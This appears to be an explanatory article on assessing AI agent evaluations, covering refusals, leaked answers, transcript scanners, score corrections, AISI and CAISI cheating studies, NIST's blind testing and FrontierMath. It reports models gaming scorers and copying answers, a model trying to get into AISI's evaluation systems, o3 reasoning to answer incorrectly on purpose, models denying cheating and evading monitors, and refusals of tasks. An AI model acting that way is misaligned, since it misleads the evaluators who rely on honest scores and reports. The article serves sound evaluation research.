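An agent capable of doing a task can still score zero because it refuses, a tool breaks or it reaches a token limit. An agent can also get full marks without doing the work, by copying a leaked answer or exploiting a weakness in the scorer. These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible average doesn't prove that the individual results are right.

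Refusals can make a score almost meaningless. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts at the institute's hacking puzzles by nine models, one of which refused in about 30% of its attempts. It mostly refused by entering an apology in the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. If a model refuses 30% of tasks and solves 40% of the rest, its pass rate is 28% when refusals count as failures and 40% when the evaluator excludes them. Neither figure shows whether it could have solved the tasks it refused.

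Faulty tasks can distort scores just as much. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the test with simulated customers. In some, the reference answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Removing the 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. However, the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them, and the corrected figure may be a little too high.

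Leaked answers raise scores. According to CAISI's *Background*, the data company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

### From a few transcripts to all of them

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) sets out a common procedure. Its authors come from the UK institute, CAISI, METR and other organisations. Its running example is a set of Cybench hacking runs with unexpectedly low scores.

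The evaluators first write down what they want to know, such as whether the test worked properly, and collect the transcripts in a database. They then read a sample, which can be partly random, but they should look more closely at runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones. Reading the Cybench transcripts showed that agents sometimes declined to continue because a step was "too dangerous".

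The next step is to turn such impressions into named failure types with specific signs that an automated scanner can look for in every transcript. The simplest kind of scanner searches for keywords. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers therefore had a language model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

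Such scanners sometimes start solving the task instead of grading the transcript, or report things that aren't in it. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner explain its decision before it gives a grade and cite the messages it relied on, so that people can check them.

People then label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's output. The sample has to include runs that the scanner did not flag, so that people can find the cases it missed. On 400 labelled runs, the refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its best possible value is 1. After looking at the results, the researchers widened one category and tested the new version on the same labelled runs, though a fresh sample would have been a fairer test.

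Once the scanner works, the evaluators run it on all the transcripts and use the results to repeat faulty runs or correct the statistics.

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes using three models to review transcripts. Each model rates its confidence in every suspected case of cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports the cases that average at least 5. The reviewers also receive the task's score and intended solution. Without the solution, they often judged legitimate ways of finding a flag to be cheating.

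### How often scanners are wrong

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested automated scanning on problems that are harder to recognise, using benchmarks from the Inspect Evals library. In the table, the hit rate is the share of real cases that the scanner flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flagged.

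| Flaw | Model used as scanner | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | GPT-5.4 | 70 | 16 |
| Leaked answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 5 |
| Broken tool | GPT-5.4 | 74 | 11 |
| Broken tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 8 |
| Task open to guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93 | 14 |
| Task open to guessing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 6 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25 | 3 |
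| Unclear answer format | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 11 |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's hit rate on broken tools runs from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners.

Scanners did badly at detecting broken tools, partly because they lacked context. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, installing missing software is part of the task, but the scanners flagged the missing software as a fault. They also found that some CORE-Bench answers could be read in the code that draws the figures, so an agent could answer without reproducing anything. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this flaw.

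Because real cases are rare, Mohl and colleagues deliberately labelled many flagged runs. This makes labelling more efficient, but the evaluator has to reweight the results. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 1,000 runs, and people read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find 25 real cases among the flagged runs and two among the unflagged. Scaled up, that is an estimated 100 real cases among the 200 flagged runs and 32 among the other 800, so the scanner flagged 100 of 132 real cases, or 76%. Without reweighting, the figure would appear to be 25 of 27, or 93%.

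A scan that finds nothing is informative only if the evaluator knows the scanner's hit rate, the share of faulty runs it catches. If 5% of runs contain a fault and the scanner catches half of them, it flags a real fault in 2.5% of runs. The chance of no such flag in 120 runs is 0.975^120, or about 5%, so an empty result would be good evidence that fewer than 5% of runs are faulty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if the hit rate is unknown, the same result sets no limit on the share of faulty runs. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of the hit rate takes about 100 confirmed cases. If one run in ten is faulty, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

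### Correcting a score

If *r* is the true share of runs with a shortcut, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the scanner flags a share

*p* = *h r* + *f* (1 − *r*).

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as judges:

*r* = (*p* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

For example, an agent passes 500 of 1,000 runs, for a score of 50%. The evaluator scans only the passes, because a shortcut in a failed run didn't raise the score. The scanner has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, both measured on passes, and it flags 85 of the 500, or 17%. The true share is then

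*r* = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10,

which means that 50 passes used a shortcut. The scanner caught 40 of them and also flagged 45 honest runs. If the 50 count as failures, the corrected score is 45%. Failing all 85 flagged runs would have given 41.5%, which is 3.5 points too low because more than half of the flags are false. If people read the 85 flagged runs and fail only the 40 real cases, the score is 46%.

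The corrected score is uncertain. A false-alarm rate measured on 100 honest runs has a standard error of 3 points. A true false-alarm rate of 7% would lower the corrected score to 43.2%, and one of 13% would raise it to 47.0%. A 4-point error in the hit rate would change the score by only about 0.3 points. When shortcuts are rare, evaluators should put much of their effort into measuring the false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected score.

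The formula becomes unreliable when the scanner can hardly distinguish faulty runs from clean ones, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools, *h* − *f* is only 0.09, so one extra percentage point of flags raises the estimate by 11 points. Evaluators also can't simply reuse error rates measured on another benchmark, because Mohl and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks.

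### Cheating in the UK institute's cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK's AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models that nobody had prompted to cheat. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

A language model read the full record of each run and labelled the run and its individual actions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs per model. The rates below come from the institute's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The intervals use the usual formula and assume independent runs.

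| Model | Runs with attempted cheating (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 (67 runs) | 11–17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 | 10–16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 | 9–14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 | 6–12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 | 5–10 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be.

AISI calls the figures lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it missed, but its post reports neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate. The figures are lower bounds only if false alarms are very rare. If the monitor caught 80% of cheating and wrongly flagged 5% of transcripts without cheating, a reported rate of 7.8% would correspond to a true rate of about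 3.7%.

The rates also count attempts, most of which may have had no effect on the score. The institute's staff review transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and they know of no case in which successful cheating got past this review. GPT-5.4's 14.1% rate therefore doesn't mean that its published scores are 14% too high.

More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and the institute attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more, but they used tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In the most serious case in the institute's study, a faulty task that was impossible to solve led a model to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. A faulty prompt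 also contributed to the incident the institute disclosed in August.

When asked about their behaviour, the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40%. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it.

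### Successful cheating in CAISI's logs

CAISI searched its own logs for cheating in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. A model can therefore cheat without breaking an explicit rule, for example by finding a solution that should not have been available or by satisfying the scorer without doing the intended task.

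Successful cheating was rare. It occurred in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on a private version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software vulnerabilities. These figures are not comparable with the British ones, which include failed attempts. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones.

A low average can hide a larger effect on one model. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of gaming the scorer came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks once each. This inflated its score by about one percentage point and did not affect the other four models' scores. On CVE-Bench, several models used the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks.

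CAISI's instructions were partly at fault. One rule forbade agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it legitimate to download the software's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes new rules that allow such downloads and warn agents that they fail if they reach the goal without using the specified vulnerability. The clearer rules also reduced the scanner's false alarms.

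### Fail, drop or rerun

Once people have confirmed a shortcut, the evaluator still has to decide how to score the run. In the example with 1,000 runs, suppose they have found all 50 passes that used one:

| Treatment of the 50 runs | Calculation | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 500/1,000 | 50.0 |
| Drop | 450/950 | 47.4 |
| Count as failures | 450/1,000 | 45.0 |
| Close the loophole and rerun; half succeed | 475/1,000 | 47.5 |

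Counting runs in which the agent took a shortcut as failures assumes that it could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. The score it would have earned honestly is somewhere between the two. Dropping the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on these tasks as on the rest, which is too generous if agents mostly take shortcuts when they are stuck. It can also leave the evaluator with no data on some of the longest tasks, as happened in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

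Rerunning is the only option that produces new evidence about what the agent can do. The evaluator should first close the loophole, then repeat every attempt at the affected tasks for every model in the comparison. This costs more, and some loopholes are hard to close. CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, where a shortcut that worked in the test may not exist. Some people think that an agent which finds an unexpected route has still shown real ability, and that its success should count. They have a point in hacking tests, since an unplanned attack that works may also work on a real server, but copying a flag from a website shows no such skill. Evaluators can accommodate both views by counting shortcuts as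 failures in the main score and reporting any dangerous ability separately. They should also publish the score with shortcuts counted as successes, and pay for a rerun if the difference would change their conclusion.

If a task failed because a tool was broken, the evaluator should repair the tool and run the task again. If the model refused the task, a rerun with a different prompt may show whether it has the skill, but the original refusal is still worth reporting because it is evidence about the model's safeguards.

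### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might follow rules more carefully than it does in ordinary use, or it might deliberately do badly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty.

Inspect Scout, the open-source scanning tool described in AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, includes a scanner that records whether the model showed awareness of being tested (yes, no or unsure). It also records whether the model did so only in its private reasoning, which details made it suspicious, and what it thought the test was for. The suspicious details can reveal a flaw that the evaluator can fix. For example, in AgentHarm, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

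A remark about being tested doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. Hacking puzzles are obviously artificial, and a model's output may mention this even when the model performs as well as it can. Such remarks may also appear during ordinary use, so Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing their rate in tests with their rate in real-world settings.

A lack of remarks about being tested is even harder to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, just as Claude Opus 4.7 usually cheated without any written reasoning. Evaluators also don't always see the full reasoning, and the UK institute lacked it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If a reliable scanner finds no such remarks in 300 runs, the evaluator can conclude that fewer than about 1% of runs contain one, but not that the model failed to recognise the test.

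The correction formula can't account for models that recognize a test without saying so, because people measure a scanner's hit rate by finding real cases in transcripts, and the transcripts don't show unspoken recognition. The evaluator can get better evidence by running the same tasks with and without the details that reveal they are tests and checking whether the model behaves differently, although this covers only the details the evaluator thought to change.

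## Who holds test questions and results: NIST's blind testing programme

Evaluators search transcripts for false scores, and those transcripts also contain the test questions and often the answers. Anyone who has the transcripts can check the evaluator's work, but could also train a model on them.

Published test questions easily end up in training data because developers collect so much text from the internet. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another in which leaked questions inflated scores more in larger models. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) mentions an early warning sign from GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming competition site and none of ten recent ones.

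Even if an evaluator keeps its questions off the internet, testing a model through the developer's interface sends them to the developer. The developer may promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't verify this, and stored questions could end up in training data by accident.

Secret tests have a different weakness because outsiders can't check them for wrong answer keys or unfair tasks. Truong and colleagues therefore want benchmark creators to keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. They take the SAT, the American university admission test, as their example. Its questions are secret, but its publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

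### NIST as a neutral host

NIST has long tested face recognition software on images that it withholds from vendors, often even after the test ends. In summer 2026 it began to offer similar tests for other kinds of AI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* dates the announcement to 27 July, and the evaluation period began in August, according to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

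NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how well leading models do on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST tests the models in order of arrival, as capacity allows.

Any model that works with AITE's programming interface and meets the evaluation criteria can enter, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. The protection of the test items also depends on where a model runs. If NIST runs it on its own machines, the developer never receives the items, but NIST would have to send them to a model running on the developer's servers.

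In its *AITE Overview*, NIST promises to post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them. This rule matters because keeping questions secret doesn't prevent selective reporting. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, and published only the best result. If 27 equally good versions each have a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average.

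NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, from very few outside models and tests to hundreds of tasks, but has set no dates for the phases.

### The first results

The first three tests are for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, an open model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests.

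| Test | Items | What the model has to decide | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 images | How likely it is that a measurement shows no quantum dot, one or two | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Genome variant curation | 10,000 images | Whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public safety events | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Whether the frames show a public safety event | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

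These numbers mean little without a baseline, but NIST's published formulas make it possible to calculate one.

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. NIST (2026) scores this test by the squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones, averaged over the three states and all the images. A program that always answers one third for each state gets at most

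((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 ≈ 0.22.

The example model therefore did worse than a program that does not use the images. It may still recognise quantum dots better than chance, because the formula penalises overconfidence. A model that always put 100% probability on one state and was right 60% of the time would score about 0.27.

NIST (2026) scores the genome test by averaging the share of faulty lists the model accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5, so the example model did significantly worse than chance, and reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44. The model may have consistently misread the images, since NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome. A fault in the prompt or the scorer could also explain the result. With a public benchmark, anyone could check a few items to find out which explanation is right.

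The public safety score is ambiguous. NIST (2026) assumes that events occur in 1% of cases and makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed event. The raw cost is then

0.01 × miss rate + 19.8 × false-alarm rate.

A system that never raises an alarm has a raw cost of 0.01. NIST's specification divides by this figure to get a normalised cost, but the results table doesn't show which version it uses. If 0.069 is the normalised cost, the model missed about 7% of events with no false alarms, an excellent result. If it is the raw cost, it is almost seven times the cost of a system that never raises an alarm. The weights are also odd, because missing an emergency is usually worse than making a dispatcher look at a few pictures. NIST may have swapped them by mistake. Outsiders can notice such problems only because NIST published the test's design, as Truong and colleagues recommend.

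NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, though it thinks some generalisation may become possible once AITE has many datasets. The warning is justified because the public safety videos, for example, are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance.

### Who can see the items and who can run the test

AITE is one of several ways to divide control over a test:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can see the items | Who can run the test |
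|---|---|---|---|
| Public | SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | Anyone |
| Semi-private | Part of ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize and a limited number of outside parties | ARC Prize and some outside evaluators, such as CAISI |
| One evaluator | PortBench | CAISI | CAISI |
| Divided | FrontierMath | Epoch AI and, for most problems, OpenAI | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| Neutral host | AITE | NIST and the data provider | NIST |

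The table leaves out leaks through developers' interfaces, which can affect every arrangement if the model is closed. The semi-private arrangement exposes the items to more people, but it lets a second evaluator check the first one's results. For example, readers could compare CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores with ARC Prize's official ones, but nobody can do this for PortBench.

A single evaluator may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that builds private tests and sells services to developers could shape the tests to favour its customers. A neutral host avoids this conflict, but its tests are no easier for outsiders to check.

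### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, which had paid for it. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems. OpenAI's support became public on 20 December, the day the company announced its o3 model and the model's 25% score on FrontierMath.

The dispute began in January 2025 with a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which complained that many contributors had not known that OpenAI was funding the project or might get their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used any FrontierMath data to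 guide the development of o1 or o3.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI could see all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch was free to test any company's model and publish the results.

This did not satisfy the critics. One contributor asked how anyone could verify that OpenAI was keeping its promise. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from the problems without training on them, by testing many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's access was exclusive, so its competitors could not do the same.

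Besiroglu's reply suggested that the holdout set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that it was still in development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it tested the model on that set.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise, and a later OpenAI model did better on problems that Epoch had withheld from the company. OpenAI also used its access to help find the errors that Epoch corrected in 2026. Few others could have found them, since only 12 of the 350 problems were public. But Epoch should have told contributors that OpenAI would see their work, and a verbal promise was a weak safeguard for a benchmark used to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

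### Testing a closed model without showing the questions

In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had tried a technical solution with several partners. The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company operating the server can't read it.

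The chip first signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The evaluator and the developer each compare this with the fingerprint of software they trust. If it matches, the evaluator uploads the questions and the developer uploads the model. The developer can hide parts of its code, but those parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, the evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

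In the pilot, the partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark and private prompts from Singapore's institute. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. An earlier trial with the UK institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2 and five test items.

The evaluator still has to trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, so the guarantee depended mainly on the chip manufacturers. If only overall scores leave the enclave, the evaluator can't read transcripts to look for broken tasks or cheating. Larger models and agent tests would need much more than the single chip used in the pilot. For now, the method is best suited to simple question-and-answer tests whose items have already been checked on open-weight models.

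### What published results leave out

Evaluators often repeat tests that others have already run, because a score published without its settings is hard to compare with their own. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how often such information is missing. They collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. None of the agent results included a description of how the agent worked or its limits on time or tokens. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outsiders filled in 16.6% on average.

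These figures probably overstate how much is unknown. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so a setting reported only in a paper could count as missing, though a reader would still have to find that paper.

Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for. The old 5% rule for ports in Inspect Evals did not account for it either.

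Evaluation Cards combine information about the benchmark, the test run and the model in one record. Software first matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

Each card lists missing settings, gaps in the benchmark's documentation, who reported the score, and whether other reports disagree. A summary version presents this in plain language for policymakers. The cards don't assign grades, and they can't recover settings that nobody recorded. The basic check also omits hardware, which can change an agent's score by several points.

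*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similarly named format that summarises all the results for one model. In its card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, six of the 11 benchmark scores have no stated metric and the section on safety tests is empty, which shows how much developers can leave out. The paper also calls for each report to include a procedure for challenging its claims.

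### Why evaluators keep full logs private

Readers could answer most of these questions from a complete log, but publishing it would also reveal the test. Sometimes the evaluator doesn't have the right to publish the test. Epoch AI, for example, needs OpenAI's written permission to share the FrontierMath problems or answers that OpenAI commissioned. Access agreements can also protect a developer's confidential information, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

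Other logs could be dangerous. FedScoop reports that the best models correctly answer about 67% of the 600 questions in DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test. The log of a single run could therefore contain about 400 correct answers on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, some of which could help someone make harmful substances. Transcripts of successful cyberattacks carry a similar risk.

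In nearly all these cases, evaluators could publish the settings, the software version and the error counts. They could also list the numbers of the questions each model got right, without releasing the questions. Other researchers could then make paired comparisons and spot questions that strong models keep failing. But a developer that has stored the questions and its model's replies could use the list to learn which replies were correct. For a closed model tested through its developer's interface, the evaluator may therefore need to withhold the list until it retires the test.
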